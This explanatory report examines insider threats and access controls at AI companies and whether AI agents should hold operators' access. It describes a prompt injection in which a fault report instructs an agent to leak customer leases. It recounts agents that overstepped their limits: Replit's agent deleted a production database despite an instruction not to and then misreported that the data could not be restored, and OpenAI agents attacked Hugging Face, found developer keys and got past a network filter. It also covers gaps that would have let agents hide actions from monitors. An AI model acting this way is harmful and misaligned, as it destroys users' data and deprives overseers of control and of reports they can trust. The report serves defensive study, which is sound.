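Experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance for *AI Security Priorities* and such a module eighth. The agenda calls for deploying confidential computing, but describes the module as something engineers still have to design and build. For now, companies that want hardware protection for their weights have to use general-purpose servers, so they still have to trust the people who can open those servers and sign their software.

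## How insiders and intruders have got past access controls

However well a company protects its servers, some people can still open them, sign their software or read the documents that describe them. Court cases and company statements show several ways such people, or outsiders using their accounts, have got past the controls. These are only the cases that someone detected, so they probably include more clumsy thieves than skilled ones.

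The table gives a judgment on how well each of the four designs would have worked if the company had applied it fully. "Missed" means nothing in the design would have hindered the insider or intruder.

| Case | Approved tools | No staff access | Broad access, protected weights | Isolation against states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer copies internal documents at Google, 2022–23 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Slowed |
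| An engineer allegedly records meetings at OpenAI, 2026 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Slowed |
| Someone edits the instructions of xAI's chatbot, 2025 | Stopped | Stopped | Missed | Missed |
| Callers trick Twitter's staff and take over accounts, 2020 | Slowed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Researchers cross from one cloud customer to another, 2024–25 | Missed | Slowed | Missed | Stopped |

Broad access performs poorly in these cases because its strongest protection covers model weights, and nobody is known to have taken weights in the first four.

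### Authorized people who took what they could reach

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on software for its AI data centres. According to trial evidence summarized in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of them work together, and a custom network card. During the same period he was negotiating a senior job at one Chinese technology company and setting up another.

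Ding already had access to the AI trade secrets he took from Google. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, prosecutors alleged that he passed the text through an ordinary application before uploading it, to avoid being caught. Google learned of some uploads only in December 2023, about 19 months after the first one. Ding told an internal investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Google locked him out of its network after learning that he had pitched his company to investors in China. While he was away, a former intern had been swiping Ding's badge at Google's offices.

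In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and each carried up to ten years in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports a sentence of 12 months less a day, still above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

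Ding's theft began three years after Google's engineers publicly presented Zero Touch Prod. Those tools guard production systems, but Ding took documents that engineers read to do their jobs. His lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, and that Google labelled confidential material inconsistently. They argued that Google had therefore not taken the reasonable measures the law requires of a company claiming a trade secret. The jury disagreed, but legally reasonable measures can still do little to stop an insider.

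An egress limit would not have helped either, because two thousand pages of plain text, at about 3,000 characters a page, come to only 6 megabytes. A 1-megabit-per-second link would carry that in 48 seconds. Compartmentalization would have slowed Ding, because he would have had to ask for files outside his work. A list of permitted destinations like OpenAI's might have blocked the uploads, but Ding used Google's own cloud service, which such a list could easily have allowed.

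CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* says that on 30 September 2026 employees found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, where staff often discussed confidential research and product plans. The device had been there for about two days. The FBI alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, planted it. Prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept private conversations, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not gone to trial.

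According to the FBI's complaint, he had also used an AI productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the places where executives met outside partners. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that the queries continued for about a month. A court filing described by NDTV adds that he looked for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for an AI venture there.

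Prosecutors have not accused him of spying. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* says they told the court in November that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. A week later they said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." His lawyer expects most of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. Prosecutors have since asked the judge to revoke the bond, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The trial is due to start on 20 January.

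OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed weights, source code or customers' data. If the allegations are true, he was trying to record conversations, which proxies and sealed servers do not protect. The shielded rooms in the SL5 draft, where microphones are banned, would have made recording harder, but only for meetings that executives chose to hold there. Any employee might reasonably ask where a room is or when it is free, so the alleged queries look suspicious only in combination. Software that flagged the combination would also flag many assistants who book rooms as part of their job.

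Insiders have also gone after users' data. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that in 2022 a court found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform. Prosecutors also accused a second employee, who left the United States before they could charge him. Approved tools can do more against this kind of misuse than against Ding's, because with ticket checks like Google's, an employee who wants to look up a dissident has to come up with a false reason first.

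### Unapproved changes to a live system

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt used on the social network X by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users, including some who had asked about other things. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* says xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

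xAI reversed the change and promised three controls, which IT-Online quotes from its statement. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

The second promise matters most because xAI already had a review process, but evidently someone could deploy a prompt without going through it. If xAI's servers had rejected any prompt without a reviewer's signature, much as Google's servers deny credentials to unreviewed programs, whoever changed the prompt would have needed an accomplice or a careless reviewer.

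Publishing prompts lets outsiders object to them, but it does not prove that the published prompt is the one in use. Apple's design could provide that proof if the prompt were part of the software that a server attests to, because any change would then appear in the public log. Round-the-clock monitoring only shortens an incident, but that still helps when a change takes effect before most engineers are awake.

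Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* points out that xAI did not disclose who had made the change. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the new checks would stop that person. The answer depends largely on whether the person was a junior engineer or someone who could order the checks switched off.

### Stolen and borrowed administrators' tools

In July 2020, a 17-year-old and his accomplices took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and other well-known people and used them to ask the public for bitcoin. New York's Department of Financial Services found that the attackers had phoned Twitter employees, posed as Twitter's IT staff, and got them to enter their passwords on a fake login page. The first employees they tricked could not use the account management tools, but the attackers used those employees' access to learn how the company worked.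 They then went after employees who could use the tools. They targeted about 130 accounts and collected more than $118,000.

The account tools were already the kind of narrow interface that Google recommends, and the attackers did only what the interface allowed. Requiring a second person to approve changes to prominent accounts, or limiting how many accounts one employee could change in an hour, would have slowed them. Physical security keys would have stopped the first step, because they do not work on a fake login page. Sealing the servers would have made no difference, because support staff would still have needed a way to help locked-out users.

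Break-ins at AI companies are less well documented. Hacktron, the security firm that reached OpenAI's shared code repository in July 2026, told Reuters that three of its researchers had used an Anthropic model to get into employees' ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

In late October, according to NDTV, the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contact information and a set of basic user account records. The two descriptions differ a good deal, and Cathedral's chief executive did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Neither company had published enough for an outsider to tell which control had failed.

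In all the reported break-ins at these two companies, including the one at OpenAI in 2023, the intruders reached systems where staff talk or share code. This could be because model weights are better guarded, but it could just as easily be because companies find out only about intrusions into busier and less protected systems.

### Faults between customers and hosts

AI cloud services often run many customers' models on the same machines. A fault in the software that separates customers can give one of them an operator's access without any employee's involvement.

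Wiz, a cloud security company, published several ways to get past access controls on AI services in 2024 and 2025. Its researchers showed that a customer of Hugging Face or of Replicate, a service that runs models for other companies, could put their own program in a file presented as a model. When the service loaded the file, the program could reach systems shared with other customers. Both services fixed the problems after Wiz reported them privately. The general remedy is to treat an uploaded model as untrusted code and run it in a sandbox with no credentials that work outside it.

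NVIDIA fixed two other faults in the toolkit that lets containers use its GPUs, one in September 2024 and one in July 2025. Either could have let a program in a container take control of the host machine. Operators had to install the updates, and Wiz advised them not to rely on containers alone to keep customers apart. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine adds a second barrier.

Approved tools do not prevent such faults from being exploited, because the attacker never requests access. Confidential computing should limit the damage, unless it has a flaw like those in AMD's processors. An isolated network avoids the problem because it has no outside customers.

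### Common weaknesses in approval tools

A company that adopts approval tools also has to defend them. *Testing Zero Touch Production Platforms and Safe Proxies*, by Doyensec, a firm that tests such systems, lists the problems the firm finds most often. It gives no counts, so readers cannot tell which problems are common enough to worry about first. Doyensec also notes that companies mostly build these tools themselves, because there are no finished products to buy, and that reliability teams usually lead the work. Preventing outages therefore tends to take priority over protecting secrets.

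The simplest weakness is permission that is too broad. A tool may limit which commands staff can run but not the options they add, and an option can turn a harmless command into a dangerous one. A rule may limit who can read user data but not which kind or how much. Teams also copy default policies without thinking, so a lax default can spread across a company. Doyensec recommends strict lists of permitted options, and templates that are safe without editing.

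Forgotten ways around access controls are harder to find. Some tools have one entrance for people and another for programs, with different rules. In others, a team's own policy can override a company-wide rule, when it should only be able to make that rule stricter. In the worst case, a tool's users can also edit the list of who belongs to a permitted group, so an attacker who gets in as one of those users can join the group. Doyensec suggests allowing emergency access only from particular rooms with extra physical security.

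Approval can be weak even when the rules are sound. Approvers often learn of requests through chat or pager messages, which an attacker may try to forge or suppress. Approval should therefore happen in a system that authenticates the request and shows the exact command. A more ordinary danger is that requesters choose their own approvers. Suppose that five of an engineer's 99 colleagues approve anything they are sent. An engineer who knows who they are can avoid the other 94. If software picks the approver at random, a bad request has about a 5% chance of going to one of the five, and each refusal gives security staff a warning.

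Logs help protect a system only if someone reads them. Google presumably had some record of Ding's uploads long before December 2023, and OpenAI's records of what its staff ask internal tools seem to have been useful mainly after the device turned up. Doyensec warns that logs of command output can contain users' data and passwords, which gives an attacker another place to find them. Companies can keep for years a record of who ran which command, delete the output sooner, and name a person who has to follow up each alert.

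Software can also approve a dangerous command because it has false information. A rule that lets engineers reboot only a small share of healthy machines depends on accurate reports about which machines are healthy, so those reports need authentication too.

### When a second approver helps

How much multi-party authorization helps depends on how many people can make or approve the request.

Suppose that, over some period, each eligible person has an independent chance *p* of being compromised, whether by bribery, threats or a stolen account. As in the earlier calculation about outages, the chance that at least one of *n* people is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the chance of at least two, subtract the chance of exactly one:

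1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

With *p* at 1%, an invented figure, the results are:

| Eligible people | At least one compromised | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 0.01% |

Requiring a second approver cuts the risk by a little more than half in the group of 100, and by a factor of more than 20 in the group of 10. Shrinking the group from 100 to 10 without adding an approver cuts the risk from 63% to 9.6%, which is lower than the risk with 100 people and two required approvers. A second approver helps most when the eligible group is small, so requiring one would have helped very little with the 160,000 people who could reportedly open many of the files Ding took.

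A company that cannot shrink the whole group can shrink one side of it. Suppose 95 of the 100 people may only make requests and the other five may only approve them. A thief then needs one compromised person on each side:

(1 − 0.99⁹⁵) × (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 0.615 × 0.049 ≈ 3%

That is far below 26%, and 95 people can still do their work. But five people have to deal with every request, and approvers stop reading requests when they get tired.

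These figures are calculated as if people are compromised independently, but collusion can make a second compromise more likely after the first. A dishonest engineer can sound out colleagues, and a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee can ask that person who else has debts or grievances. The formula can therefore understate the risk, though it overstates it when two compromised people work for different parties and never find each other.

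A shared cause of compromise has a similar effect. A manager may order a whole team to approve something, or one software flaw may expose everybody's laptop. Suppose half of each person's 1% risk comes from a cause that compromises everyone at once. The chance that at least two of ten people are compromised then rises from 0.4% to about 0.6%, and requiring a second approver cuts the risk about ninefold instead of more than twentyfold. Requiring a third could not bring the risk below 0.5%, because the shared cause would compromise all three. If the whole 1% came from the shared cause, extra approvers would not reduce the risk.

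The two people who approve an action should differ in ways that matter to an attacker, for example by reporting to different managers, using different kinds of device and working in different offices. This slows approval and is probably worthwhile only for a few actions, such as exporting weights or changing the approval rules.

### Who can restrain the people who set the rules

An administrator who controls accounts may be able to satisfy a two-person rule alone by using a second account. An executive can do the same by ordering a subordinate to approve the action. A risk calculation based only on the number of people understates the risk from the most senior staff, who are few but have power over everyone else.

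Technical measures can deal with much of the risk from administrators. The people who create accounts should not run the approval system, and neither group should be able to edit the logs. Changing the approval policy should require more signatures than the actions it governs. A company could also delay each policy change by three days and notify everyone affected, so that nobody could quietly relax a rule on Friday night and restore it on Monday. Urgent changes would need an exception to the delay and a review afterwards.

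Executives are harder to restrain, because they can replace the people who run these measures. OpenAI employees took security concerns to top leaders and the board, according to Reuters' sources. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after that year's break-in. Warning the board this way depended on an employee who was willing to bypass his managers.

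A stronger arrangement would automatically alert a board committee to certain events, including any use of emergency access by an executive and any change to who can reach the weights. The head of security could report to that committee, and only the committee could dismiss that person. This works only if the board is independent of the chief executive. Where one person controls both the board and the company, only someone outside can refuse that person's requests. An outside evaluator who has to countersign each software release, as discussed for sealed servers, could block a release but could not control what executives say in meetings or tell staff to copy.

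Governments can demand answers, but usually do so late. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August, after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The announcement alleges a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" at OpenAI, which the investigation has yet to prove. A subpoena can compel answers even from an executive whom no engineer would dare to refuse, but it cannot undo a leak, and a company with poor logs may have little to hand over.

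### Evidence that regulators could demand

Three sets of rules already give regulators some basis for asking about insiders. As Delaney and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally. Developers must report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice are asked to go further and protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out of the company's systems. The two American laws set no minimum standard for safeguards, so a company can comply by accurately describing weak ones.

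Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence on insiders into means, motive and opportunity. Means covers how much more an internal model would help someone build a weapon or attack a network than a public one would. Motive covers background checks for high-risk roles, breaches of security rules, malicious or not, and the number of people the company has flagged as a concern. Opportunity includes how many people have each kind of access, as well as monitoring, rate limits and multi-party authorization. They also want to know whether staff can confidentially report that someone is trying to recruit or threaten them.

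A company may flag nobody because its staff are loyal or because it isn't looking, and it may record few breaches because discipline is good or because its logs are poor. A count of the people with access is more useful. If it includes executives, cloud providers' staff and everyone who can add others to a group, the company can't improve it just by looking less carefully. Such a count is also cheap to produce. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), the former Justice Department official John Carlin advises developers to begin with an inventory of their proprietary data and who can reach it. The defence's figure of 160,000 suggests what Google might have learned from such an inventory before 2022.

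Regulators could add three measurements that are harder to fake. The first is the time between a violation and its discovery, which was about 19 months for Ding's first upload. The second is the share of requests that approvers refuse, since a rate near zero may mean nobody reads them. A low rate can also mean staff make few bad requests, so the third is a test in which an outside team with ordinary employee accounts submits requests that approvers ought to reject, mixed in with the usual ones.

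Such a test shows more when it includes more planted requests. If approvers let 5% of bad requests through, the chance that they would refuse 60 in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so 60 refusals out of 60 is decent evidence that the true rate is below 5%. That result does not show how approvers treat requests from the chief executive, so, with the board's consent, some of the planted requests should appear to come from senior managers.

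Delaney and colleagues also recommend penetration tests in which the tester plays an insider who has a government's help. Like the access counts, the results would go to regulators in confidence, so the public would have to rely on the regulator. According to the guide, the value of such reports is limited by the regulator's ability to assess them. A regulator would need engineers who can read an approval policy and spot the group that can edit its own membership.

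## Whether AI agents should have operators' access

An approval policy written for people may not cover the AI agents that now do some of their work. At AI companies, agents write code, run experiments and maintain systems, which can include the systems that train and test the next model. The designs for limiting access were mostly meant to protect a model from people. A model that can change its developer's code is itself an operator, so the company has to limit the model's access too.

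In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study a typical AI company whose coding agents can write to its code and infrastructure. They define loss of control as when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a company could lose control just because its agents change the code faster than staff can check it, even if no agent disobeys an instruction.

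### Narrow tools or an insider's access

One view is that a company should treat an agent much like an outsider and give it only a few tools for its current task. Okta argues that an agent's permissions should change with the job it is doing. For example, an agent that summarizes one email does not need access to the whole mailbox. Okta sells software for managing access, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its argument applies the familiar principle of least privilege to a program whose next step is hard to predict.

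OpenAI now applies a strict version of this view to models in training. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents get only the browsers and coding environments that their training tasks require.

The opposing view is that agents need access as broad as an insider's to be useful. An agent investigating a slow service may have to read the logs of five others, and nobody can list them in advance. Pistillo and colleagues accept that agents will have such access and ask how to control them. Their June 2026 memorandum concerns the United States government, where models already run on classified networks. They argue that a model can cause harm through authorized access, which is what makes someone an insider, but that most of the official rules refer to "a person" and so may not cover models.

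Pistillo and colleagues recommend three measures. An agency should test whether a model misuses its access in the specific setting where the model will work. It should monitor the model continuously and block harmful actions promptly. It should also have controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests and the monitoring. The agency would decide beforehand which behaviour would lead it to revoke a model's access, and would keep checking the model after buying it.

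The evidence for treating models this way comes mostly from experiments in which models leaked information, sabotaged tasks or tried to copy their own weights. The memorandum cautions that behaviour in such tests may not carry over to real use. Three of its four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of behaviour and might gain work from the first recommendation.

The memorandum goes too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. A company can put a model through thousands of trial tasks before giving it access, which it cannot do with an employee. The threat of prison may deter an employee, but it gives no comparable assurance about a model. Copies of a model also share weights, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. A second copy is therefore a poor second approver, just as approval by two people is weaker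 when the same thing could compromise both.

The two views are closer than they appear, since narrow tools are one of the controls that could still work when tests and monitoring fail. The remaining disagreement is over how much an agent should be allowed to access before anyone has foreseen a need for it.

### The confused deputy

An agent with legitimate access can do harm on behalf of someone who has none. Norm Hardy described the general problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an example from a commercial time-sharing system. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Users could choose the file where the compiler wrote debugging information. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

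The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The compiler was acting for both the company and the user, and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for each file.

Suppose the company behind the contract assistant uses an agent to handle fault reports. The agent reads each report, finds the bug, edits the code and installs the fix, using a credential that lets it deploy software. One report contains a plausible complaint followed by an instruction to send copies of customers' leases to an outside address. A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and cannot always tell them apart. If the agent follows the instruction, the deployment system installs the resulting change because the agent's credential is valid, so the sender has used the agent's authority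 without stealing a password.

Hardy's remedy was to attach authority to each request. A program names a file by presenting a capability, a token that identifies the file and grants the right to use it. The user could have given the compiler a capability for a file of their own, but not for the billing file. Similarly, a fault report would come with no right to deploy anything, so an agent working on it could propose a change but not install it.

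This works less well for agents than for compilers. Hardy's compiler could use one capability for the statistics and another for the debugging file. Anything an agent has read may influence anything it writes, so the company has to treat the whole proposed change as possibly the sender's work.

One precaution is to divide the job between two agents. The first has no credentials. It reads the reports and fills in a fixed form with the feature that failed, the time and the error code. The second sees the form and the source code, but never the sender's own words. This leaves much less room for a hidden instruction, though it also discards details that might help find the bug. A person should still review the change before it goes live.

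### Accidents without an attacker

Agents have also damaged live systems when nobody was trying to mislead them. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without permission. The agent deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore it.

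The ban on changes was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent could still delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones and offer a mode in which the agent could plan but not make changes. With separate databases, an agent that ignored an instruction during development could destroy only test data.

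A second case involved an engineer's own permissions. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted and rebuilt a live environment in December 2025, interrupting an AWS service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, saying that the engineer in charge had broader permissions than expected, and said it had since required peer review for access to production. A person or an ordinary script with those permissions could have done the same damage, which is a reason not to let an agent inherit all of its user's permissions.

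### Credentials for an agent

When an AI agent works under an engineer's account, the logs do not show whether the agent or the engineer acted. If each agent has its own identity, linked to the person who started it, investigators can tell the two apart, and the company can cut off the agent without locking out the engineer. NHI Mgmt Group, an industry group for software identities, recommends this separation and advises companies to replace standing credentials with access for the task at hand. It also warns that approval given only at deployment is of little use once someone connects the agent to new tools or data. OpenAI includes agent identity among its controls on the persistent agents it runs itself.

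Short-lived credentials reduce the harm from a confused agent as well as from a thief. In the fault-report example, the agent could have permission to read one service's code for an hour. After a person approved the fix, the deployment system could issue a credential valid only for the version that person had reviewed, identified by its fingerprint. A later message could not redirect that credential to different code. A safe proxy could also hold the credential and use it for the agent, so that the credential never appeared in the text the agent reads or in its memory files.

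Agents may also find credentials that nobody meant to give them. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI's agents found developer keys for government data in an incident involving the US Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. A company therefore has to remove stray keys from the places its agents can read. The system that receives a key should also check which program is presenting it.

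The controls can then depend on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. For an agent that maintains a service, a company might set them as follows.

| Action | Control |
|---|---|
| Reading code and error counts for the service | A log |
| Editing and testing code | A sandbox with no live data |
| Restarting a server | A safe proxy that limits how many restart at once |
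| Deploying a change | A person's approval of that exact version |
| Deleting live data | A person's approval, and a delay before the deletion is final |
| Sending data outside the company | Fixed destinations, and a person's approval for any other |
| Changing its own permissions, monitoring or logs | No access |

The last row is the hardest to enforce, because agents that write code may work on the programs that are supposed to restrain them. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers' published documents describe access rules, lists of permitted commands, automated checks and sandboxes in some detail, but do not identify who writes the rules that these controls enforce. Reviewers look at one change at a time, so they might allow ten small exceptions that each seem reasonable but together give agents a power that nobody would have approved. Someone should therefore regularly compare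 agents' total permissions with those of six months earlier.

The published documents also name someone who can temporarily widen the use of a model before an audit, but nobody responsible for narrowing it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that their finding covers only public documents, and that companies may have people in these roles without saying so. Their imaginary company combines practices from several developers, and other analysts might have found different gaps.

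### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which runs could resume. On 18 August it announced more lasting changes, which it told reporters were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It had also found that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety framework.

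Several of the August changes reduced what agents could reach. OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for programs written by models and for software that an attacker might compromise through a model's output. It redesigned its networks so that breaking into one program would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might have been vulnerable.

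Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run that used tools. From July, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on its stronger models. If the monitoring system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it would page the safety, security and research teams. If they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they were expected to pause the work.

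The arrangement failed its first publicly documented test. On 20 September, a model in training got past a network filter to consult an outside chatbot while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), which takes its timings from OpenAI's report, the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic stop that staff expected did not happen, causing confusion.

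How much an agent can do in that time depends on its speed. If *k* agents each take *v* actions a minute and the company needs *t* minutes to stop them, the number of actions is:

*N* = *k* × *v* × *t*

If one agent took six actions a minute, it would take 900 in two and a half hours, 180 in half an hour, and three or four in 35 seconds. A hundred agents would take 18,000 in half an hour. A delay that would be acceptable with an employee under suspicion can therefore be far too long with agents.

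OpenAI stopped frontier training for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. Models in training now use a stored copy of part of the web instead of the live internet. OpenAI had kept some connections for measurements, logging and authentication, and it had teams of its own agents look for weaknesses in them. It found that "almost every one of these services" had flaws that gave limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws. It said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) that the agents had found no route they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

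Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

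*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November as a central way to stop research jobs. A job that uses agents must be linked to an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough to run. The job gets an identification number from Control Room and sends it with each request to the inference engine that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system has ordered the job to stop, Control Room blocks all its further requests within 35 seconds.

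This check is part of the inference engine rather than each job's code, which researchers change often, so an agent cannot remove it just by editing a job. If Control Room fails, the engine refuses every request, which would stop research across the company. OpenAI has accepted that risk to avoid running agents that it cannot stop. However, the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to intervene, so Control Room does not shorten any debate about whether an alarm is genuine.

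### From training to internal use

OpenAI's rules become much looser once a model has passed a safety review and staff start to use it for practical work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's November description of its safeguards, says that employees can then let the model use the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI admits that this raises the risk. At this stage it relies more on the model's own training, and it says it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. OpenAI therefore moves from the narrow-tools view during training to something close to the insider view once a model is at work.

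That makes sense only if the review can show which models are ready. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports some encouraging results. In one test, the company gave models very hard security tasks and left a tempting way to attack the surrounding systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had refused an action.

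As with planted requests that test approvers, a perfect score still leaves some uncertainty. If 100 independent trials found no misbehaviour, that would be decent evidence only that the rate is below about 3%, and a company's agents might have similar opportunities to misbehave thousands of times a day. Real work could also differ from the tests. OpenAI has since held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

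OpenAI has asked outsiders to examine this evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff can use some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers. Apollo will check, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use and whether their reasoning would have revealed it. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo can explain publicly how any redactions affect its conclusions, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

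### What approval costs

Companies use agents largely because they are fast, and requiring a person to approve every step removes that advantage. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions to do work that would take an engineer eight hours. If each approval takes a minute, approving every action takes almost 17 hours, longer than the engineer would need alone. Approving only 20 actions takes 20 minutes. In this example, the agent saves no labour once 48% of its actions need approval, and the approver would probably stop reading carefully well before then.

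A company can require fewer approvals if it makes more actions reversible. If deleted data stays recoverable for a week, a mistaken deletion is only a nuisance, and an agent may not need permission for it. A leak can't be undone, so a person should review information before an agent sends it outside the company, even when each message looks trivial. Classifying actions individually as reversible or irreversible can also miss their combined effect. An agent might make 50 changes that are each easy to undo but that staff could not untangle quickly during an outage.

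Software can do some of the reviewing, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. The reviewing models would need broad access to read what they monitor. One way to limit the risk is to let them stop jobs but not start jobs, approve exceptions or relax rules. A faulty or deceived reviewer could then interrupt a lot of work, but could not give another agent new powers. It could still let a harmful action pass, so the few irreversible actions should also need a person's approval.

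OpenAI warns that the safeguards on Astra may sometimes halt legitimate work, including defensive security and long-running tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. People using ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task stops if it was started by software that calls the model through the API. If such a task were stopped halfway through repairing a service, the outage could last longer, so operators would need a way to finish or undo the repair without the agent.
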